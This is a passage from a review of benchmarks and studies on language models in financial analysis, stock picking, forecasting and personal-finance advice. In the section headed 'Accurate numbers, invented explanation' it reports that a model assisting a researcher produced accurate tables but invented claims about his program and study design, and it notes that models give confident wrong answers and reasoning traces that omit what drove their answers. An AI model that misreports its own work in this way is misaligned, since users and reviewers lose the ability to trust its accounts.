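DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" more often than V3, by 10 points in English and 37 in Chinese. Since the two models share a base model, this is some evidence that reasoning makes a model less likely to choose an unsupported option.

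But a model can choose "none of the above" without noticing that a condition is missing. It can silently fill in the usual assumption, work out the original answer and find that it isn't among the options. The researchers therefore also checked whether the explanations of eight open models named the missing condition. Fin-R1 named it most often, on 42.5% of the English questions, and chose "none of the above" on 84.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" on 89.1% but named the condition on only 20.7%, and its average stated confidence was 95.7. It named the condition on 1.1% of the Chinese questions.

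Fin-R1 sometimes identified the missing condition and then wrote another 200 to 300 tokens about unlikely scenarios. A short request for the missing fact would be more useful to an analyst.

Some of the open models' results look unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 10.5% on the complete Chinese questions, far below its score on the incomplete ones. The researchers set a 1,024-token limit on replies from models they ran themselves, which may have cut off much of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's scores are also identical to two decimal places under both ways of marking in both languages, so one set of results may have been entered twice.

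### Finding the right figure in full statements

A real annual report contains far more figures than any one calculation needs. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinIndices, a test built from the full statements of 829 Chinese listed companies. Its inputs average about 16,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for FinQA. Three experts checked the answers to the 640 test questions. Of these, 483 require one value and 157 require a table of several indicators or periods.

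Many of the questions depend on the period that a figure covers. Chinese companies' interim reports give totals since January, so the third-quarter report covers nine months. Suppose a company reports revenue of 300 million yuan for the first half of 2025, 220 million for the first half of 2024 and 500 million for all of 2024. Its revenue for the twelve months to June 2025 is:

300 + 500 − 220 = 580 million yuan

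Some prompts include reports that the calculation doesn't need, and others leave out a necessary report. For example, to find fourth-quarter cash flow, a model has to subtract the nine-month total from the full-year total. If the nine-month report is missing, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

Other questions require the model to classify balance sheet items. One asks for Fute Technology's total invested capital, meaning shareholders' equity plus interest-bearing debt. Equity was 1,000.0 million yuan and interest-bearing debt was 154.0 million, for a total of 1,154.0 million. The company also had 215.0 million yuan of notes payable, which sound like borrowing but in Chinese accounts are usually interest-free bills owed to suppliers. A model that included them would overstate invested capital by 19%, even if it added the figures correctly.

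Tong and colleagues asked the models each question with and without the indicator's formula. All the general models had thinking turned on. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
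| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 60.9 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.2 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 22.7 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 41.3 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

The best models got about one in five single-value questions wrong even with the formula. Without it, their scores on tables fell by roughly half. Tong and colleagues conclude that models lack accounting knowledge, but some of the wrong answers may follow a different convention. The researchers' turnover formulas use a 360-day year. In the earlier example, that would give 9.9 receivable days instead of 10, so a model that used the more familiar 365-day year would be marked wrong.

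They also argue that having to produce a table reduces a model's capacity to reason. Their marking makes this hard to judge. A table has 7.75 values on average and scores zero if any of them is wrong, so a model that got each value right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 73% of tables right. That is close to the best scores with the formula. But the marking is also lenient in one way. It checks only that each correct number appears somewhere in the table, so a model could swap two rows and still pass.

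One model had to compare a company's net assets at the end of a first quarter with those a year earlier. It used the figure for the start of the year instead, which was in the next column of the balance sheet, and reported a fall of 3.25% when the correct figure was 4.22%. Smaller models also made scale errors, such as writing −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16 after converting the units.

Errors in the answer key may affect scores even more here than in the older question sets. With the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% on the tables that experts had audited and 26.6% on a separate set that they had not. The other leading models show similar gaps. The software that generated the answers probably made many mistakes, perhaps including some of the same mix-ups of periods and line items.

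Reporting periods cause trouble outside China too. A-Team Insight describes a test by the data company Daloopa in which agents retrieved figures more accurately for American companies than for others. One reason is that American companies more often end their financial year in December. When a company's year ends in March instead, "revenue for 2025" could refer to either of two reports.

### Evidence buried among other files

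When a question is about a company's own statements, it is clear which document to read. An analyst with a shared folder of memos, minutes and reports has to find the relevant ones first. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured how much worse models perform when they have to do this search. He wrote a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and 41 questions about them, then tested one leading model from each of six companies. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole folder. It could search the files and run code in both conditions.

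The questions require two to five linked look-ups. To decide whether a fund may buy more of a bond, for example, a model has to find the version of the fund's mandate in force on the meeting date, the clause on concentration and the fund's current value. These are in three documents with no cross-references. For a five-link question, the model may have to start from a credit downgrade and work out which holdings it affects, what the mandate requires and whether a hedge is available.

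The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the cost of each one.

| Model | Relevant files only | Whole folder | Five-link questions, whole folder | Cost per correct answer, relevant files | Cost per correct answer, whole folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9 | 78.9 | 66.7 | $0.06 | $0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 71.4 | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| GLM 5.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 66.7 | $0.11 | $0.59 |
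| Qwen 3.8 Max | 87.0 | 74.0 | 52.4 | $0.17 | $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 67.5 | 38.1 | $0.18 | $1.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 47.6 | $0.40 | $0.61 |

Adding the irrelevant files lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, and a correct answer cost up to seven times as much. When given the whole folder, the models answered 92% to 100% of the two-link questions correctly but only 38% to 71% of the five-link ones.

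The irrelevant files explain only part of that last result. GPT-5.6 Sol got 66.7% of the five-link questions right with or without them, and Claude Fable 5 did slightly better with them. Combining five facts was hard even when the model had little to search. There were also only seven five-link questions, and Sánchez assigned the number of links when he designed them, without proving that they couldn't be answered in fewer.

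A limit on searching also affected the results. Claude Fable 5 used up its search budget in 55% of its attempts with the whole folder and then had to answer. It got 72% of those right, compared with 87% of the attempts it finished before the budget ran out. A bank that allowed more searching might see a smaller drop in accuracy, at a higher cost.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Every model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When given the whole folder, the six models together rated their confidence at 80 or higher for 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 for only 9%. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

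Calibration differed widely between models, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, and 81% of those were right, so a reader could hardly use its ratings to decide which answers to doubt. Qwen 3.8 Max was right 93% of the time when it rated an answer at 90 or above and 43% of the time when it gave a lower rating. A reviewer with limited time could find most of Qwen's mistakes by starting with its low-rated answers.

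### Accurate numbers, invented explanation

Sánchez had a different problem with Claude Fable 5, which was helping him prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from his result files, but in the same session it wrongly described what one of his programs did and claimed that the study had no test of questions with many links. It then listed likely objections from reviewers, based on a study design that it hadn't checked.

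Sánchez noticed the false claims because the account contradicted what he knew of his own study. When he challenged the model, it wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The model generated this admission too, so it doesn't show how the false claims arose.

This is a single case, and the work wasn't financial analysis, but the same combination could easily occur in an investment memo. A model might correctly report that a retailer's margin fell from 12% to 9% but attribute the fall to higher freight costs when the filing gives discounts as the reason. A reviewer who only checked the figures against the accounts would not catch the error.

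### How solid is the drop in accuracy?

Sánchez's marking software accepted an answer if it contained the expected text or a number close enough to the expected one. It rejected some correct answers written in another form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them. He agreed with the software on all 39 answers for which a second automatic check had given the same result, so the software probably didn't accept many wrong answers.

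The review also found faults in the questions. Two contradicted their source documents. The answer key for a third required a detail that the question didn't ask for, and only three of the six models happened to include it, which created a difference between models unrelated to their ability.

All six models did worse with the whole folder, but without the two defective questions, the drop in accuracy is clearly larger than chance would explain for only two, Qwen 3.8 Max (13.7 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (17.9 points). With only 41 questions, we can't rank the models or say how much worse most of them became. Under more generous automatic marking, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more falls from 72% to about 50%.

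### A deal from start to finish

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task comes with a short request and about 19 files, including spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, some of which contradict one another. Experts wrote an average of 84 grading criteria per task, covering the final figures, the evidence the agent found and used, and whether that evidence supports its decisions.

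Each of the 22 models was tested ten times on each of 21 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 54% to 55%. With so few tasks, the differences among these four could be due to chance.

In the sample task, an investment firm is deciding how much to offer for a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5m when the deal completes and another $3m if two parts for a customer, Quarrie, go into production. The agent has 18 files and must recommend a price to the firm's investment committee that afternoon.

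The valuation starts from EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). After correcting the company's books, the agent should arrive at $7.180m for 2025. But the firm's pricing rules require sustainable EBITDA, which depends on which customer programmes are likely to last and comes to $7.520m. Similar companies trade at 8.735 times EBITDA. The table shows the calculation with each figure, in millions of dollars.

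| Step | Sustainable EBITDA | 2025 EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 7.520 | 7.180 |
| Value of the business (EBITDA × 8.735) | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Less net debt | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Less working capital adjustment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most the firm should pay | 53.9 | 50.9 |

The second column contains no arithmetic error, yet it undervalues Corliss by about $3m. Both EBITDA figures come from the same files, and each is correct for some purpose.

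The Quarrie parts offer another chance to go wrong. Both need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each then needs its own field trial, with a 90% chance. The probability that both reach production is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%

The firm's rules exclude a programme below 80%, so Quarrie adds nothing to sustainable EBITDA. A model that considered only one part would get 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and might include Quarrie.

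### Finding a fact without using it

The firm can also choose the completion date. One group of shareholders must receive $18.5m in cash when the deal completes. Waiting until 1 April 2026 changes how the shareholders divide the proceeds, which lowers the price needed to pay that group from $52.06m to $50.80m. Several agents found the clause that lets the firm choose the date, but no leading model used it to save the $1.25m in any attempt.

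Such mistakes can combine. With the correct EBITDA, an agent that overlooked the later date would recommend $52.06m, which is too much but still below the $53.9m limit. If it also used the 2025 EBITDA, it would calculate a limit of $50.9m and advise the committee to abandon a deal that was worth doing.

Hahn and colleagues give other examples of correct calculations from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the wrong earnings subtotal to calculate how much a company could borrow. In a task on drug royalties, they correctly applied the payment caps and milestones to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel. When a finance chief and an analyst disagreed, agents made little effort to find out who was right.

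These examples don't show how common such errors are. The best evidence on that is still Yang and colleagues' review of failed attempts to build financial indicators, in which data errors far outnumbered calculation mistakes. In longer assignments, an early mistake also affects everything after it. If an agent chooses the wrong EBITDA, it can also fail the criteria for the valuation, the price limit and the recommendation. A score of 57.6% therefore doesn't mean that the agent made a separate mistake on each criterion it failed, or that more than half of its work is fit to use.

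Bankers have also judged whole pieces of work by models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, they found none of the outputs fit to send to a client, although more than half of the bankers would use the work as a starting point. Starting from a model's work helps only if the banker can find the faulty inputs faster than an analyst could do the task from scratch.

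### Shorter research questions

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests narrower work, mainly questions about public companies that an investment banking analyst might answer from filings. Agents have two hours and the same six tools, including web search and a calculator. Under version 2's rules, an answer received no credit if it failed a check on an essential fact or number.

In one of its questions, choosing the wrong revenue figure can reverse the conclusion. The question is whether the American health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than a minimum share of premiums on medical care, either 80% or 85% depending on the plan. In 2020, Centene had medical costs of $86.3bn and premium revenue of $100.1bn, so the share was 86.2%. The accounts also report premium and service revenue together, at $103.8bn. Dividing by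 that figure gives 83.1%, which is below the higher minimum and would wrongly suggest that the company as a whole owed a rebate.

In version 2, the best score was 84.8% on analysing earnings but only 34.5% on financial modelling. One modelling question asked for a valuation based on discounted cash flows, which are future cash flows converted to their value today. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, did its calculations one at a time and failed most of the checks, with figures that were close to the expected ones but outside the allowed margin.

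Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. As of 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. The top 20 models are within seven points of one another.

### Why do the two rankings disagree?

The best models on DeepFinance are not always the best on Finance Agent. The next table gives each model's score, with its rank in brackets, and its average cost and token use per task.

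| Model | DeepFinance, % | Cost | Tokens, millions | Finance Agent 2.1, % | Cost | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6 (1) | $6.73 | 2.4 | 60.4 (31) | $7.82 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8 (2) | $8.63 | 10.5 | 67.9 (3) | $8.91 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6 (3) | $6.94 | 22.6 | 67.3 (7) | $6.95 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3 (4) | $1.17 | 2.5 | 61.8 (21) | $1.63 | 0.6 |
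| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.4 (8) | $2.84 | 6.7 | 67.7 (4) | $4.32 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.0 (9) | $1.73 | 16.5 | 65.4 (13) | $1.64 | 2.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8 (14) | $0.50 | 6.4 | 67.5 (6) | $0.18 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.3 (16) | $0.13 | 3.9 | 65.4 (12) | $0.37 | 1.5 |

Thirteen models appear under the same name in both the DeepFinance and Finance Agent rankings, and the rank correlation between their scores is only 0.27. GPT-6 Astra comes first on DeepFinance and 31st on Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, comes sixth on Finance Agent and costs 18 cents a question there, but on DeepFinance it meets about half as many criteria as GPT-6 Astra.

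The ranks exaggerate some of this, because many models have almost the same score on Finance Agent and GPT-6 Astra is only nine points behind the leader. But the tasks also differ. A research question has one correct answer in public filings, while a deal requires the agent to reconcile private documents and keep its decisions consistent over a long assignment, so a small model may manage the research question but lose track of the deal.

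The software differs too. Vals AI gives every model the same tools, while Hahn and colleagues ran each model in the program its users would normally choose, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The marking may also matter, since an answer could lose all credit for one wrong figure under version 2's rules, whereas DeepFinance gives credit for each criterion.

Even within one test, models with similar overall scores can be good at different kinds of work. Rogo, which makes AI software for finance, found that three leading models scored within 0.3 points of one another on its 928 questions. GPT-5.5 was strongest on mergers and capital structure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on financial statements, and Claude Opus 4.7 on forecasting and private capital. A firm choosing a model can learn more from the scores for its own kind of work, or from testing the models on a few of its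 past assignments, than from the overall ranking.

### Does more reasoning explain the better scores?

We can't tell from either ranking whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more reliable. Every model in DeepFinance ran at a high or maximum reasoning setting, so there are no results with little or no reasoning to compare. The models also differ in size, training and software.

Token counts are a poor substitute because they include the documents that an agent reads, often several times, as well as the text it writes. On DeepFinance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used nine times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra without scoring higher. Claude Haiku 5.5 used nearly seven times as many and scored 18 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

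Cost is no better as a measure of reasoning because the price per token varies so much between models. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive model in DeepFinance, at $12.02 a task, and met 45.6% of the criteria. Sonnet used seven times as many tokens but cost little more than half as much. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.17 a task and scored about as well as models that cost six or seven times as much.

To isolate the effect of reasoning effort, researchers would have to run one model at several effort settings with the same files and tools, as *Argo-Bench* did for companies' data tasks. DeepFinance would suit this experiment because it scores the use of evidence separately from the final figures. The results would show whether a model uses the extra effort to question its inputs or to repeat a calculation that was already correct.

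## Does reasoning improve forecasts, stock picks and financial advice?

There is little good evidence that reasoning improves forecasts. In the best-known study, a step-by-step prompt made a model better at predicting whether a company's earnings would rise, but nearly all the forecasts were for years that the model's training data covered. Later tests on stock picks and personal finance use current questions, but they don't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

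### Predicting next year's earnings

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary model, whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. The model received only the company's balance sheet and income statement. The researchers removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1, and put all the accounts into the same format. Their full sample has 150,678 sets of American accounts from 1968 to 2021.

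A simple prompt asked only for the prediction. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to work like an analyst:

1. Describe notable changes in the accounts.
2. Choose some financial ratios, write down the formulas and calculate them.
3. Explain what the ratios mean for the business.
4. Combine all this into a prediction, with a paragraph of reasons.

The table shows the share of correct predictions in the 39,533 cases where at least three human analysts had also made forecasts.

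| Forecaster | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Assuming that last year's change repeats | 49.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 52.3 |
| Analysts, within a month of the company's results | 52.7 |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.4 |

The chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by 8 points and made the model more accurate than analysts who knew the company's name, its industry and the news. But earnings rose in 56.3% of these cases, so always predicting a rise would have beaten both the simple prompt and the analysts' early forecasts. The chain-of-thought prompt was only 4 points more accurate than always predicting a rise.

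On the full sample, a small neural network that the researchers trained on the previous five years of accounts was about as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo (60.5% versus 60.3%). The same step-by-step prompt barely helped the older GPT-3.5, which was 52.3% accurate on a fifth of the sample.

### Did the model already know the answers?

Look-ahead bias is the error that arises in a historical forecasting test when the model's training data includes the outcome. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to April 2023, so it may have included news of these companies' actual earnings.

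Kim and colleagues give three main arguments against this explanation. When they asked the model to name the company behind a set of accounts, it was right 0.07% of the time and mostly guessed famous names such as Tesla and Amazon. Its accuracy also fell to about 50% around the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020, when a model that recognised the year should have done well. Finally, they had the model use 2022 accounts to predict 2023 earnings, which companies reported after its training data ended. It was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 53.1% for analysts and 59.1% for the neural network.

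A total accuracy score can't separate skill from memory. Suppose a model remembers the outcome in a share *m* of cases and gets a share *s* of the others right:

*accuracy* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

A score of 60.4% could come from skill alone, or from a model that remembered 21% of the outcomes and guessed the rest at random (*s* = 50%). If the longer prompt had added no skill to the simple prompt's 52.3%, it would have had to make the model recall the outcome in about 17% of cases. That seems high, because the model could almost never name the company.

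In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) make this argument formally. They prove that if a model has seen the outcomes, its forecasts alone can't be used to tell how well it would have done without them. They also measure how well GPT-4o remembers past data. Its figures for the American unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before its training cut-off and 0.26 points for later dates.

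Telling the model to forget later events doesn't help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters from then until its training cut-off. Its accuracy after the training cut-off was 40%, although that period contains only about five quarters.

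Removing names also doesn't always stop a model from identifying a company. The researchers gave GPT-4o the opening remarks from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, with the names, numbers, places and dates masked, and it correctly identified the company, quarter and year. This result doesn't transfer directly to Kim and colleagues' study, because accounts in a standard format contain fewer clues than a speech. But a model might still associate a pattern of figures with a later outcome, even if it can't name the company.

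There is some evidence that models' forecasts rely partly on memory of past outcomes. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Levy found in 2024 that altering the figures in financial statements cut models' accuracy to the level of chance. This fits the memory explanation, but altering the figures can also destroy real information about the company. In *Caution Ahead* (2025), Levy argues that look-ahead bias, which occurs when a model's training data includes the outcomes it is asked to predict, may explain a large part of models' apparent ability to predict. He also argues that their numerical reasoning is very poor.

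Li, Tu and Zhou (2024) studied how GPT-4 predicts earnings from companies' press releases and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that the model did worse than analysts. This doesn't contradict the result from anonymised accounts, because the model worked from different material, but it suggests that the lead over analysts may not carry over to other kinds of document.

Kim and colleagues' strongest evidence is the 2023 forecasts, but these cover only one year. The sample was probably large, since 2021 alone supplied about 5,000 companies. However, companies' earnings move together with the economy, and the model's accuracy in individual years since 2002 has ranged from 49% to 61%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a short test after the cut-off should not be used to check a long one before it, because the short test could miss a substantial effect of memory.

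Kim and colleagues report no result for the simple prompt in the 2023 test, so the 8-point gain from step-by-step instructions comes entirely from years before the cut-off.

A change of prompt can produce a gain only in the years before the cut-off. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), GPT scored the threat that companies faced from competitors. Telling GPT that the scores would be used to predict earnings made them better predictors, but only before the cut-off. The chain-of-thought prompt may have worked differently, and running both prompts on several years of new accounts would show whether it did.

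### Why the written reasons can't settle the question

Suppose a retailer's sales rose by 8% while its profit margin fell from 12% to 10%. A model could justify a forecast of higher earnings by writing that demand is strong and costs should return to normal. It could also justify a forecast of lower earnings by writing that the company is using discounts to raise sales. Both explanations use correct figures, and an analyst might accept either.

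A model that has memorized the outcome can therefore give reasons that fit that outcome, and its trace will look just like the trace of a real forecast. The trace may not mention the memorized outcome either, since the hint experiments showed that models often leave out what changed their answers.

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo's written reasons by training a second neural network to predict earnings from that text alone. The second network was right 59.0% of the time, and its predictions had a 94% correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy comes from its analysis. But the second network would also be able to predict earnings from the text if GPT-4 Turbo had remembered the outcomes and written its reasons to justify them.

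Their most useful result is how much each part of the text contributed to the second network's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55.7% without the ratio analysis and to 57.1% without the description of trends. It stayed at 58.9% without the final paragraph of reasons, so the paragraph a busy reader is most likely to read added almost nothing to the calculations before it.

### Fairer tests of forecasting

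The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cut-off. This leaves little data, because a new model has only a few months of such events and developers soon replace it. Another remedy is to train models on text up to a fixed date, as *DatedGPT* (2026) did for a series of models. This keeps later events out of the training data, but training from scratch is expensive, and a bank can't use those models to measure how well GPT-6 or Claude would forecast.

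*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a statistical test for existing models. For each news headline, the researchers record the model's signal (1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad) and estimate how likely the model is to know the material already, which they call LAP. Slides on the same work, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the equation:

*next-day return* = *β₁* × *signal* + *β₂* × *LAP* + *β₃* × *LAP* × *signal* + *error*

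The important number is *β₃*. Suppose *β₁* is 0.1% and *β₃* is 0.4%. A change from a neutral to a good signal is then associated with a return 0.1 percentage points higher if LAP is 0, and 0.5 points higher if LAP is 1. A positive *β₃* means that the signals work better on material that was probably in the model's training data, which suggests memorization. The researchers apply the test to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 and compare the results with those for 7,568 headlines from 2024.

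Look-ahead bias doesn't distort every test, and anonymising the text, the usual remedy, can remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a model read companies' earnings calls and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade their debt. Its estimates were better with the original text than with an anonymised version, both before and after the training cut-off. If the model had been remembering outcomes, the advantage should have been larger before the cut-off, but it wasn't. Removing names had apparently removed real information about credit risk. A low score on anonymised documents may therefore understate how well a model would do in practice, where it can see which company it is reading about.

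### Trading results that disappear

Historical tests of trading systems have the same problem. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes the paper *Profit Mirage*, in which AI trading agents earned very high returns on historical data, sometimes thousands of percent. When the researchers tested the agents on data from after the training cut-off, even the best lost at least half their performance.

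Survivorship bias can also inflate returns. It arises when a test includes only companies that still exist, so the model can never buy one that later failed. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), an earlier project, FINSABER, found that much of the extra return from language models disappeared after its researchers corrected for both biases.

### A live test on Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two economists at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, avoided look-ahead bias by collecting predictions before the market moved. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the Ibex 35, at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. Each portfolio bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest-scoring.

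The researchers used three methods. The first was a simple question about which shares would beat the market. The second was a structured prompt that specified six categories, such as valuation and recent news, with two measures in each and fixed weights. In the third, a person reviewed the structured answers, pointed out mistakes and had the model correct them.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the third method "chain-of-thought reasoning", but it measures the value of human review. The platforms may have reasoned internally under all three methods. The table shows the average monthly return above the index, in percentage points.

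| Platform | Simple question | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

An extra 3% a month would be exceptional for any fund, so these returns warrant skepticism. They cover only ten months, and the paper mentions no deduction for trading costs. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe all four results with human review as statistically significant, but they seem to use thresholds meant for large samples. With ten monthly returns, a *t*-statistic normally has to exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the *t*-statistics for Gemini (3.12) and Perplexity (3.01) exceed that threshold, while those for ChatGPT (2.02) and DeepSeek (1.68) fall below it.

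Human review raised returns but not the accuracy of the predictions. Across all 35 companies, 57.9% of the models' predictions about whether a stock would beat the index were correct with the structured prompt, and 57.1% were correct after review.

The human review may also have introduced some look-ahead bias. The models answered the other prompts on the first trading day of the month, but the review could continue after that. Reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but someone who had seen a bank's shares fall all week might still have looked harder for mistakes in a high score for that bank.

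### The mistakes behind the scores

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also examined how the models had reached their scores. They sort the mistakes into four groups.

| Where the mistake arose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for Amadeus IT; inventing a closing price of 18.40 |
| Interpreting it | Treating a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign; adding debt in dollars to a market value in euros |
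| Calculating | Reporting a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56; repeating an old final score beside new calculations |
| Checking and explaining | Admitting that a return on equity was wrong and then using it again; giving every bank the same score of 0.85 |

Some of these mistakes would be hard to notice in a fluent answer. In one case, a model combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. If a company earns €2 a share and its price has risen from €20 to €30, that mistake gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 10 instead of 15, which makes the share look much cheaper than it is.

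A single misconception can also move a share up or down the ranking. The price-to-earnings ratio makes up 60% of the valuation category, which is 20% of the total score, so the ratio accounts for 12% of the total. Suppose a share with a low ratio should get 0.9 on this measure, but a model that treats low ratios as bad gives it 0.1. The total score falls by 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.10, which could easily keep the share out of the top five.

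The researchers don't report how often each mistake occurred. They say the models improved considerably over the ten months, with better arithmetic and fewer invented facts, but that all four kinds of mistake still occurred in January 2026. All the platforms have since released newer models.

### Do official filings help?

In a further test, the researchers uploaded each company's regulatory filings from the previous month, asked for a score based on them, and averaged it with the original score. Gemini's free version couldn't read attachments when the test began, so this part covers only the other three platforms.

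According to the paper's summary, filings made the forecasts more accurate. The share of correct predictions rose from 56.8% to 57.9%, but the effect on returns depended on the method. The published comparison includes Gemini only in the results without filings, so the next table excludes it. The table shows the average monthly return above the index, in percentage points.

| Platforms | Filings | Simple question | Structured prompt | With human review |
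|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | No | −0.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| | Yes | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek | No | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| | Yes | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Filings helped most when the user had asked a simple question and the model had little other information. DeepSeek often failed to finish reading long documents, and including its results turns the gain for structured prompts into a loss. With human review, returns fell even excluding DeepSeek. Perplexity's returns rose from 3.5% to 4.0%, so ChatGPT's must have fallen from 3.0% to about 1.8%.

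One possible reason is that an annual report describes a year that ended months ago, while the portfolios' results depended on the next four weeks. Averaging a carefully reviewed score with one based on old information could make the reviewed score worse. The differences could also be due to chance, because the results cover so few months.

### Advice on personal finances

Good financial advice depends on the person's income, debts, age and tax position, and on rules that change every year. In September 2026 the British company Saturn published a test of how well chatbots answer financial questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax.

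An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in service passed 43% of the time on average. They passed 54% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Claude Opus 5 in reasoning mode did best, with 61% overall and 33% on the hard questions.

All-or-nothing marking lowers these scores, as it did for the tables of financial indicators. A model that included each of eight required points 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 43% of the time.

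Most of the failures seem to have been omissions: 18.4% of failures lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3% of failures. The headline claim of "wrong 57% of the time" therefore sounds worse than what Saturn measured, although an omission can still be expensive if it is the deadline for a tax relief.

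Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it benefits if consumers distrust general chatbots. The consumer group Which? has no such product, and it also found too many inaccurate and misleading answers when it tested six AI tools in September 2025. That test had only 40 questions, some of them about health, law and travel.

Saturn's ranking doesn't show whether reasoning helped. Randall gives no score for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off, and the models differ in many other ways. Paid models passed 51% of the time and free models 37%, but the paid models may be larger and newer as well as having more time to reason. Running one model at several reasoning effort settings would help answer the question, especially if Saturn counted omissions and false statements separately. With more reasoning, a model might add a deadline it would otherwise have left out but still use an outdated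 tax threshold.

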